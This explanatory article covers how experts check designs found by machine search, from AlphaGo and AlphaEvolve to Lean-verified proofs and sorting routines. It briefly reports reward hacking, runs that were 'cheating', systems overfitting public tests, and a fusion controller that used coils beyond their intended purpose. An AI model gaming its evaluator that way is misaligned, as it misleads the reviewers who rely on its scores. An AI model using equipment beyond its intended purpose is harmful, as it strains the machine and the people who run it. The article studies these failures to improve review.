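# How human reviewers evaluate algorithms and designs discovered by machine search

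## What machine search produces and what a reviewer must decide

Machine search is any automated procedure that proposes many possible solutions to a problem, scores each one and keeps the best. Engineers and scientists have used it for decades, and since about 2023 they have increasingly paired it with language models that write code. It has produced sorting routines, methods for training neural networks, chip circuits, layouts for gravitational-wave detectors and constructions in pure mathematics. Some of these outperform everything experts had designed by hand, while others work only on the test used to select them. Reviewers have to tell the two apart before a company builds the chip or a mathematician relies on the construction, and they are often judging something that no human colleague would have designed.

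A candidate is any solution the search generates. The evaluator is the program or measurement that scores candidates. The discovered design is the candidate that the search returns for people to review. The specification states what a correct result must do, including the conditions under which it must work. The evaluator should test exactly what the specification requires, but it often tests something narrower.

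### The search loop

Machine search proposes candidates, scores them, selects the better ones, and repeats with new candidates based on those. For example, it can be applied to the cap set problem, where the task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with no three on a line. In a small case, the grid is three by three, and each of its nine points has two coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2. Three different points count as a line if their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and their second coordinates do too, so some lines run off one edge of the grid and come back at the opposite one.

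The score is the number of points, and the evaluator discards any set that contains a line. Suppose the search currently holds (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), for a score of 3, and proposes three ways to add a point. Adding (0,2) completes a straight row, and adding (2,2) completes a line with (0,1) and (1,0) that wraps around the edge, so the evaluator discards both sets. Adding (1,1) makes no line and scores 4, so the search keeps that set and continues from it. Each of the five remaining points would now complete a line, and 4 is the highest score possible on this grid.

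A computer could check all 512 subsets of nine points. In eight dimensions, the same problem has around 3^1,600 possibilities, according to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), so the search has to be selective.

The main kinds of machine search differ in how they propose candidates. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes new members by randomly changing or combining good ones, and drops those with low scores. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a game or simulation, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favor actions that earn more. The result is a way of acting, such as a controller for a machine. Program search with language models is a newer form of evolutionary search in which the model rewrites code. FunSearch, introduced by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023,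 repeatedly gives a language model two good versions of a short function, prompts it to write a better one, and scores the result. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites entire files of up to hundreds of lines and can optimize for several scores at once.

Both systems usually search among programs that build an object rather than among the objects themselves. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that many good mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre ones may have none. In most of their AlphaEvolve runs, each candidate was instead a small search program with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could. A reviewer may therefore receive a finished object, a program that builds it, or a program that searches for it. The search program is generally the hardest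 to interpret.

### Why the results can look strange

An evaluator scores a design only on the criteria its author wrote into it, so symmetry, tradition and readability count only if someone adds them to the score or if they happen to raise it. A human designer instead starts from textbook solutions and tends to stop at something colleagues will recognise.

Language models learned from code that people wrote, and their output can resemble it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues observed that FunSearch leaned towards symmetric solutions and human-looking code, which older evolutionary methods did not. Their system also favoured shorter programs by design. Other outputs are much harder to read. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. The mathematicians rarely judged a candidate by reading its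 code, which could exceed 1,000 lines, and instead looked at score charts, pictures and the constructions themselves. In hardware, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a rewritten arithmetic circuit and stresses that such a proposal must first pass verification that it still works correctly.

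The best-known case of expert surprise comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly by reinforcement learning, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. At move 37 of the second game it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, placing a stone diagonally against an opposing one. Go players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the account of David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team. He says players were so shocked that they wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The match report in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls it the apparent turning point of the game. According to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis,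 professional commentators kept changing their minds during the game about who was ahead. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. Silver adds that players now consider the move reasonable and that it is part of ordinary Go knowledge.

Experts should not simply defer to the machine, even though commentators could tell very little about the quality of AlphaGo's moves from how odd they looked. AlphaGo made a fatal mistake in game four and lost. In game five, its move 48 looked like a similar error to the professional commentator Michael Redmond, and the report in the American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016) left open whether an odd early move was a slip or a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game.

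### Five questions about a discovered design

If appearance is a poor guide, a reviewer has to settle more specific matters:

- Is it correct?
- Is it as good as claimed?
- Is it new?
- Does it work for a reason that will hold elsewhere?
- Does it respect requirements that nobody wrote down?

A design can pass on some of these and fail on others, and each calls for different evidence.

A result is correct if it meets its specification, and the work of checking this depends on how much the claim covers. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. They wanted constructions that work for infinitely many primes, so computing the result for a handful of primes could raise their confidence but not prove the claim. In three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for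 the size of the sets and a proof, and the researchers compared the formula with computed sizes. For one construction, a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, and the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

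Claims about quality are always relative, usually to a baseline, the existing method that a new one competes with. FunSearch produced rules for online bin packing, which means putting items into as few equal bins as possible as the items arrive. On one standard set of test problems, its rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for "best fit", a common rule that puts each item where it leaves the least space. On simulated data with 100,000 items, the figures were 0.03% and 3.79%. These are real gains over the rules people use most. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that earlier evolved rules with a memory of past items could already beat best fit, so a reviewer would want to see the new rule compared with those before calling it the best available.

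Which run is reported also matters. Only four of 140 FunSearch experiments found the record cap set in eight dimensions. The set is still valid, but anyone who claims that the method reliably produces such records has to report the other 136 experiments. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) ask for the distribution of results rather than the best case.

It is hard to judge how new a result is. When Google DeepMind first tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. Even an improvement can closely resemble older work. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya construction matched a published one everywhere outside a three-dimensional part of the space, although nobody had explicitly given it the paper.

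A search can also improve a program's score by changing only its numerical constants. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four program-search systems and took programs from the middle of some mathematical runs. They kept each program's structure fixed and used a standard tuning method to try 24 settings of its constants. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score from the full run. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the late progress on such tasks is tuning, which may be useful but does not produce a new algorithm.

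A held-out test, which uses data or tasks the search never had access to, can partly show whether a design will work elsewhere. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs whose public scores on programming-contest problems had been improving and rescored them on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems examined, meaning that they had fitted the public tests at the expense of the private ones. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points in private testing while another lost 1,610 despite a higher public score.

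An explanation helps a reviewer judge how a discovered algorithm will behave in cases the tests don't cover. The bin-packing rule came from training on small problems and did even better on larger ones, and the researchers could see a plausible reason. The rule puts an item into a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving gaps that nothing will ever fill. Without such an explanation, the reviewer is in the same position as one mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, who could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy".

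Experts leave requirements unwritten when they seem too obvious to state. Dharna and colleagues recount how a team trained a reinforcement-learning controller for a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils for fusion research. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which impressed physicists who had doubted that it could. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine that the score did not account for. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, so the team retrained the controller without access to those coils.

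### When checking is easier than finding

For many problems, a reviewer can check an answer with far less work than it took to find it. Finding a factor of 8,051 requires a search, but checking that 83 is a factor takes a single division, which gives exactly 97. If the number has hundreds of digits, finding a factor can take more computation than is practical, but checking one still takes only a moment.

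The record cap set, which contains 512 points in eight dimensions, is also easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a checker can take each of the 130,816 pairs, compute the third point and confirm that it is not in the set. An ordinary computer does this almost at once, and the reviewer need not understand the program that produced the points. The check shows that a valid set of 512 points exists, but not whether a larger one does. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

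This advantage shrinks when the specification is incomplete. Peran and colleagues survey systems in which a language model translates a plain description of a problem, such as stock planning, into equations for a solver. In one set of tests with several interacting constraints, the solver could process 91.1% of one model's formulations, but only 0.5% of them were correct. The rest ran without errors but encoded the wrong problem. An incomplete specification also allows reward hacking, in which a candidate earns a high score without doing what the evaluator's designers wanted.

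A different problem arises when scores are noisy, meaning that they vary from one trial to the next. The winner of a long search is then likely to have been lucky. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error. The highest score will be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the true value. Measuring the winner again and reporting only the new score removes this bias.

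Some effects appear only at scale. Running a new training method on a huge neural network may take too much computing to repeat thousands of times, so the search uses a proxy task, a smaller stand-in, and the reviewer has to judge whether the gain carries over to the full-size network. Small gains can also be hard to confirm without large-scale use. Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, a figure from more than a year of use. A test on a few machines over a few days probably couldn't distinguish an effect of that size from ordinary variation. Peran and colleagues note that program search has so far succeeded mostly where scoring is fast and reliable, which is also where review is easiest.

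### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can approve a flawed design (a false acceptance) or reject a sound one (a false rejection). Expert intuition can lead to either error because it rests on experience with designs that people made, and a search can produce designs well outside that experience.

In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn nearly rejected a correct result from a program he had written. The program assembled virtual quantum-optics experiments from standard laboratory parts, and he was using it to look for complex forms of entanglement, the linked states that particles of light can share. Krenn was sure that two sources of photon pairs, each offering three possible linked states, could produce at most nine (three times three) dimensions of entanglement, but the program returned a design with ten. He told Dharna and colleagues that he needed a few days of discussion with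 his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to see why. The program had arranged the light paths so that which crystal had produced the photons became a further property to entangle, a technique related to an experiment from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about. His arithmetic was right, but it assumed that each crystal would emit one pair. A reviewer with less time or curiosity could reasonably have concluded that the tenth dimension came from a software bug.

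People tend to accept a result too readily when it looks like success. Bäuerle and colleagues quote a mathematician who found that often, when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". People make the same mistake about each other's work. Lee Sedol's move 78 won him game four against AlphaGo, and commentators called it brilliant. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that when Redmond carefully analysed the position afterwards, he became convinced that the move did not work and had only provoked AlphaGo's blunder.

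A flawed circuit that reaches production will probably fail visibly, but a sound design that a reviewer rejects is usually shelved, so nobody learns how it would have performed. Famous cases in which a strange choice proved right, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, are therefore weak evidence about how often experts reject good designs, because they include only choices that somebody tried.

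## Checking matrix multiplication and Fourier transform algorithms by proof

Reviewers can sometimes prove that a discovered algorithm gives the right answer on every input. Methods for multiplying matrices are the easiest to prove correct because the proof needs only school algebra, and a reviewer can complete it without knowing how anyone found the method. Recent algorithms for the Fourier transform and for multiplying very large whole numbers need much longer proofs, and computers now check some of these.

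### Strassen's method

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computer graphics, physical simulations and neural networks all depend on multiplying matrices. For two-by-two matrices A and B, let A21 be the entry in row 2 and column 1 of A. The entry in the same position of the product is A21B11 + A22B21, which combines row 2 of A with column 1 of B. Each of the product's four entries takes two multiplications, so computing all four this way takes eight.

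In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. His method first computes these products:

- M1 = (A11 + A22)(B11 + B22)
- M2 = (A21 + A22)B11
- M3 = A11(B12 − B22)
- M4 = A22(B21 − B11)
- M5 = (A11 + A12)B22
- M6 = (A21 − A11)(B11 + B12)
- M7 = (A12 − A22)(B21 + B22)

It then adds and subtracts them to get the entries of the answer, C:

- C11 = M1 + M4 − M5 + M7
- C12 = M3 + M5
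- C21 = M2 + M4
- C22 = M1 − M2 + M3 + M6

To check C21, a reviewer expands M2 and M4. The sum (A21 + A22)B11 + A22(B21 − B11) becomes A21B11 + A22B11 + A22B21 − A22B11. The two A22B11 terms cancel, leaving A21B11 + A22B21, which is correct. C11 expands to 12 terms, ten of which cancel in pairs, leaving A11B11 + A12B21.

Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method uses four, so it gains nothing on a single pair of small matrices, but it saves work on large ones. In every product above, the A entries are to the left of the B entries, and the check never swaps them. The method therefore still works when each entry is a block of a larger matrix, even though order matters in matrix multiplication. Applying it twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Applying it ten times multiplies matrices with 1,024 rows and columns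 using about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

The same check works for any scheme of this kind. After expansion, each output is a sum of terms such as A22B11, each with a coefficient. Two-by-two matrices have four outputs with 16 possible terms each, which gives 64 coefficients. Eight must equal 1 and the other 56 must equal 0. Four-by-four matrices have 4,096 coefficients, which a patient person could check by hand and a computer can check in well under a second. The arithmetic must be exact because some searches work with rounded decimals, and a scheme whose coefficients come out at 0.999 may be close to a correct one or may have no correct version nearby.

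### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used reinforcement learning to look for such schemes by playing a game, which Chen and Jiang (2026) describe in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. The game starts from a three-dimensional table of numbers, which for two-by-two matrices holds the 64 required coefficients. Each move adds one multiplication to the scheme and subtracts its contribution from the table. The aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible, and any scheme that reaches all zeros is guaranteed to be correct.

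AlphaTensor found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A term that appears twice vanishes in that arithmetic, but with ordinary numbers it would be doubled and make the answer wrong. AlphaTensor also reduced the record for five-by-five matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within a week, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer transformed that scheme step by step into one with 95.

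In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a scheme for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The company published the coefficients and a short program for checking them, so anyone could repeat the check.

Specialists then asked how widely the new scheme applied. A complex multiplication normally takes three or four real ones, so for matrices of real numbers the scheme needed more multiplications than Strassen's 49. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed that drawback by applying a change of coordinates that keeps a scheme correct. Their version has only rational coefficients and still uses 48 multiplications.

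Others objected that 48 was an old number. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published an identity that also gives 48:

a1b1 + a2b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1a2 − b1b2

The product a1a2 involves only a row of the first matrix and b1b2 only a column of the second, so the method computes each once and reuses it. A four-by-four product then needs 48 multiplications: 32 for the 16 entries, eight for the rows and eight for the columns. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970. However, expanding the right-hand side gives b2a2 where the left-hand side has a2b2. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so the methods fail when the entries are themselves matrix blocks. This rules out the repeated use that makes Strassen's method valuable.

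| Method | Multiplications (4×4) | Works when |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | always |
| Strassen, used twice | 49 | always |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | entries can swap order |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | entries can swap order, and halving is possible |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | arithmetic is modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex coefficients are allowed |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025 | 48 | halving is possible |

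AlphaEvolve's scheme was therefore correct and new among methods that work on blocks, but it was not the first to need fewer than 49 multiplications. The algebraic check could confirm that the scheme was correct, but people who knew the literature had to determine which earlier methods to compare it with.

### A counterexample with a short check

In July 2026 a single formula settled the Jacobian conjecture, a much more famous problem about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Wherever it is not zero, the map is reversible near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so two different inputs can never give the same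 output.

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, explains the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can quickly confirm. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second input, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the three output coordinates are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Because two inputs share one output, the conjecture is false in three dimensions and therefore in all higher ones. The two-dimensional case is still open.

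Levent Alpöge found the map with Anthropic's language model Claude Fable. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it very casually on X. The informality hardly mattered, since readers could do the calculation themselves. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their machine-checked proof to the day of the announcement, and other people published formal checks the same day.

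The quick check did not explain why the formula works. A determinant built from these polynomials could have had 1,329 non-constant coefficients, but all of them are zero. Tao judged that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map. Mathematicians later traced it to the familiar operation of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same product. Tao could explain most of the construction this way, but he verified one step by calculation and still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

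### Claims that cover every size

A reviewer can check a matrix multiplication scheme for one size, or a single counterexample, with a finite calculation. Claims about how an algorithm's number of operations grows cover infinitely many input sizes, so they need a general proof, as do the Kakeya constructions for infinitely many primes. One example is the Fourier transform, which turns a series of n samples, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so computing the outputs one by one takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, shares work between outputs and takes about n log n operations. For a million samples, it takes roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

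The Walsh–Hadamard transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, uses only additions and subtractions. For inputs a, b, c and d, its outputs are a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d and a − b − c + d. Computing each output separately takes 12 operations in total. A program can instead compute a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d in four operations, then combine them into the four outputs in four more, for a total of eight. Anyone can check this case by expanding the expressions, but only a general argument can show that a similar saving holds for every larger size.

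On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including algorithms for the Fourier transform and for integer multiplication that take slightly fewer than n log n steps. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) uses 1234 × 5678 to show how closely the two problems are related. Multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding the products for each position gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying the tens turns these into 7,006,652. For very long numbers, it is much faster to get the same list by taking the Fourier transform of both numbers, multiplying the results position by position, and transforming back.

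The new multiplication algorithm keeps this outline but performs the transforms differently. It arranges the values in a multidimensional array and works along all dimensions at once, which reduces much of the task to huge batches of Walsh transforms. It then adds and subtracts partly finished transforms within a batch so that each transform takes slightly less work.

*Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, set the previous record, which experts widely believed nobody could beat. David Harvey was one of the few people equipped to judge the new algorithm, because it builds on his own. After two weeks of hard work he published *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), calling the claim plausible. He had tried to read OpenAI's papers but soon gave up, and questioned Claude Fable about the main one until parts of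 the argument made sense to him. He stressed that he had not checked the proof in any serious detail. He said a formal proof in Lean would greatly increase his confidence, provided that a Lean expert had checked the definitions and the main statement, but he knew of no such proof at the time.

Harvey's note is a careful expert review, but a language model did most of the checking in it. He expected that thousands of copies of leading models had examined the argument and that people would have heard if they had found a fault. The lack of a reported fault is evidence that the argument is correct, although models with similar training may well miss the same mistake.

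### What Lean checks

On 24 November OpenAI went further and settled the cost of the Fourier transform almost exactly, in a standard model called a linear circuit. The cost is the number of steps, called gates, each of which multiplies two inputs or earlier results by fixed weights and adds them. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that about n√(log n) gates are enough, apart from an arbitrarily small extra power of log n, and that every circuit needs at least a constant times n√(log n).

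A reviewer has to check the two halves differently. The first needs a construction, which here starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform. When a circuit processes many inputs together with suitably shifted signs, a fairly simple polynomial gives nearly all the results, and the circuit corrects the few exceptions, whose positions are known in advance. The second half is a claim about every possible circuit, so no number of examples could establish it. OpenAI's proof shows that if a circuit were too small, a matrix could be split into two simple parts, and then shows that no such split exists.

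Lean checked both halves. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier results or a few basic axioms, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Another program, Comparator, checks that the finished proof proves exactly the statement in a separate "challenge" file and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

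This greatly reduces what people have to read. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release in which checking the formal translation meant reading twelve statements, compared with 249 pages of mathematics. Outsiders can also rerun the check. Within a day of the November release, the blogger Ikesan had rebuilt the Fourier proof on a personal computer in about four hours and found no gaps or extra axioms. Ikesan also tested the check by changing the power of log n in the theorem from 1/2 to 1/3, and it failed, as it should have. Ikesan ran the check outside the official protected setup and had to patch four compatibility problems by hand.

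Without formal proof, errors can survive in a convincing manuscript. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a warning from the notes to OpenAI's October collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". That month OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a Lean version, after someone found a sign error.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

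The kernel cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended. If someone defined the product of two matrices by multiplying entries in matching positions, Lean would accept a proof that n² multiplications are enough. The theorem would be true but would not be about matrix multiplication. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) recommends challenge files because they give everyone the same target, but warns that the target could be wrong.

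OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication has a smaller mismatch between the formal proof and the manuscript. Computer scientists write ω for the lowest exponent such that large n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω arithmetic operations. Strassen's method showed that ω is at most about 2.81, and later work had lowered that bound to about 2.371 by 2024. In October OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compared the Lean statement with the manuscript and found that the manuscript allows algorithms to use division while the Lean version doesn't. This makes little difference to ω, since Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite number systems an algorithm can avoid division without raising the exponent. But the formal proof does not cover everything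 in the manuscript, and a reader who checked only that a Lean proof existed would miss this.

The manuscript also gives a minimum for each matrix size, which is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n-by-n matrices. For four-by-four matrices the minimum is 12, far below AlphaEvolve's 48. The theorem settles how the number of operations grows with matrix size, but it doesn't show whether 48 is the fewest possible for the four-by-four case.

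Outsiders have checked this result by rebuilding the Lean proof and, for the October half, by writing their own proofs. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a rebuild of the whole Lean proof, which two separately written checkers accepted. Rafael Pass found an independent proof of the October half, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended that result to every number system in which division works. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) is an account for other specialists. A rebuild guards against a faulty or dishonest check. A new human proof also tests whether the statement makes sense, because the person has to work out what it means before proving it.

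### Costs that the theorem leaves out

A theorem about speed depends on which operations count as steps. In the linear-circuit model, moving data and reading memory don't count, although they take up most of the time in real FFT programs. The model also allows weights of any size, although very large ones can ruin the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic. Even without these problems, the possible gain is modest. With a million samples, log n is roughly 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so replacing one with the other would make even a perfect implementation only four or five times faster. OpenAI gave no figure for the constant factor, which could easily cancel out that gain.

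The October algorithms have even less practical use. In the first version of the integer multiplication paper, the exponent of log n falls from 1 to 1 − 2⁻¹⁸². For numbers with a billion bits, this saves less than one part in 10⁵⁴, before counting any extra work the method requires. vitalik.eth calls such algorithms "galactic", meaning they are faster only at input sizes nobody will ever use. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the Fourier algorithm faster in a "VERY theoretical sense".

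Harvey, however, looked at the same tiny number and called the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous". Earlier records had improved on each other by factors that grow far more slowly than any fixed power of log n, however small. The algorithm is therefore worth celebrating as theory, though engineers would be right to keep it out of software libraries.

A search can also score algorithms by their measured speed. One version of DeepMind's AlphaTensor timed its algorithms on particular chips and found some for large matrices that ran 10 to 20% faster than commonly used ones. Algorithms tuned for one chip gave a smaller speedup on another. Speedups like these have to be measured on each chip because they can't be established by proof.

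### Whether the result is new and whether anyone understands it

Checking a proof in Lean does not establish whether the result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Those solutions could all have passed a formal check. Novelty was easier to judge for the 2026 results on multiplication and the Fourier transform, because specialists had followed the records for decades and knew that nobody had found an algorithm faster than n log n.

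Those specialists had been less reliable about what was true. Most had believed that n log n was the limit for multiplying integers. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was 2. A reviewer relying on expert opinion would probably have rejected both results.

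People have been much slower to understand new proofs than to check them. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the 372 results, although some already had Lean proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI's proof of it had already been verified in Lean, but she found that she could not read it without help from AI. The proof cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply, and it relied on a construction she called "alien craziness".

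This may not matter to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to adapt the method, simplify it or judge whether a variation would work. Harvey suggested that mathematicians may need to ask language models to "explain it to me like I'm human". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding major AI results. The average result in the collection took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, while Harvey spent two weeks on a single paper and understood only a small part of it.

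## Reviewing machine-found sorting routines for a standard library

Routines that sort three, four or five numbers are so short that a reviewer can run them on every case that matters and needs no general proof. Programs usually sort a long list by splitting it into smaller and smaller pieces, so one long sort calls these routines many times. In 2022 LLVM, an open-source project that makes compilers and other programming tools, added three such routines to its C++ standard library, a collection of ready-made functions for C++ programs. They came from a DeepMind system called AlphaDev, which Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*.

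### The assembly game

AlphaDev writes assembly code, in which each line is one instruction to the processor. An instruction can copy a number between memory and a register (one of the processor's few working slots), compare two registers, or copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. Mankowitz and colleagues turned the task into a single-player game. Each move adds an instruction, and the evaluator runs the unfinished program on test inputs and compares the results with correctly sorted lists. The reward depends on correctness and speed, which the evaluator measures either by counting instructions or by using running times from real machines. AlphaDev started with no examples of sorting code.

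AlphaDev had to beat human-designed sorting networks, which always make the same comparisons in the same order. To sort A, B and C, a network can compare B with C, then A with C, then A with B, swapping any pair that is in the wrong order. Each step takes four instructions, and loading and storing the three numbers takes six more. The total is 18 instructions, compared with 17 for AlphaDev's routine.

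| Routine | Instructions, human design | Instructions, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly four | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly five | 46 | 42 |
| Up to three | 33 | 21 |
| Up to four | 66 | 37 |
| Up to five | 115 | 63 |

The largest savings are in routines that accept lists of different lengths. The human version checks the length and then runs a separate sorting network for each length. For lists of up to four numbers, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three and, if there is a fourth, puts it in place with a shorter routine. LLVM adopted only the routines for exactly three, four and five numbers.

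### Testing every ordering

A routine that only compares and copies numbers treats 10, 50, 20 exactly like 1, 3, 2, so a reviewer has to test each possible ordering only once. Three numbers have 13 possible orderings: six in which all the numbers differ, six in which two are equal, such as 1, 1, 2 or 2, 1, 2, and one in which all three are equal. A three-number routine that passes all 13 tests is correct for every input. AlphaDev's evaluator ran such a complete set during the search, so no candidate could get a full correctness score by working only on the tested cases.

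The number of orderings grows very quickly, as Mankowitz and colleagues show in their supplement:

| Numbers to sort | Orderings without ties | Orderings with ties included | Lists of only 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

A computer can easily run half a million tests, but AlphaDev had to repeat its tests for millions of candidates, which slowed the search even when sorting only six numbers. Twenty numbers have more than two quintillion possible orderings, even without ties.

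Tests of a sorting routine should include inputs with ties, because a routine can sort any set of different numbers and still fail when two are equal. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024), which reports an exhaustive search for short sorting routines, argues that testing the orderings without ties is enough. The following routine for three numbers is a counterexample. To sort x, y and z, first swap x and y if x is larger. Call the smaller of x and z "low" and the larger "high". If y is greater than high, return low, high, y; if not, return low, y, z. This sorts any three different numbers, because if y is not the largest then z must be. But for 2, 2, 1, y is equal to high, and the routine returns 1, 2, 1. The routine needs only 11 instructions apart from loading and storing, the same as the shortest ones that Ullrich and Hack found, so their collection presumably includes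 some that fail on ties.

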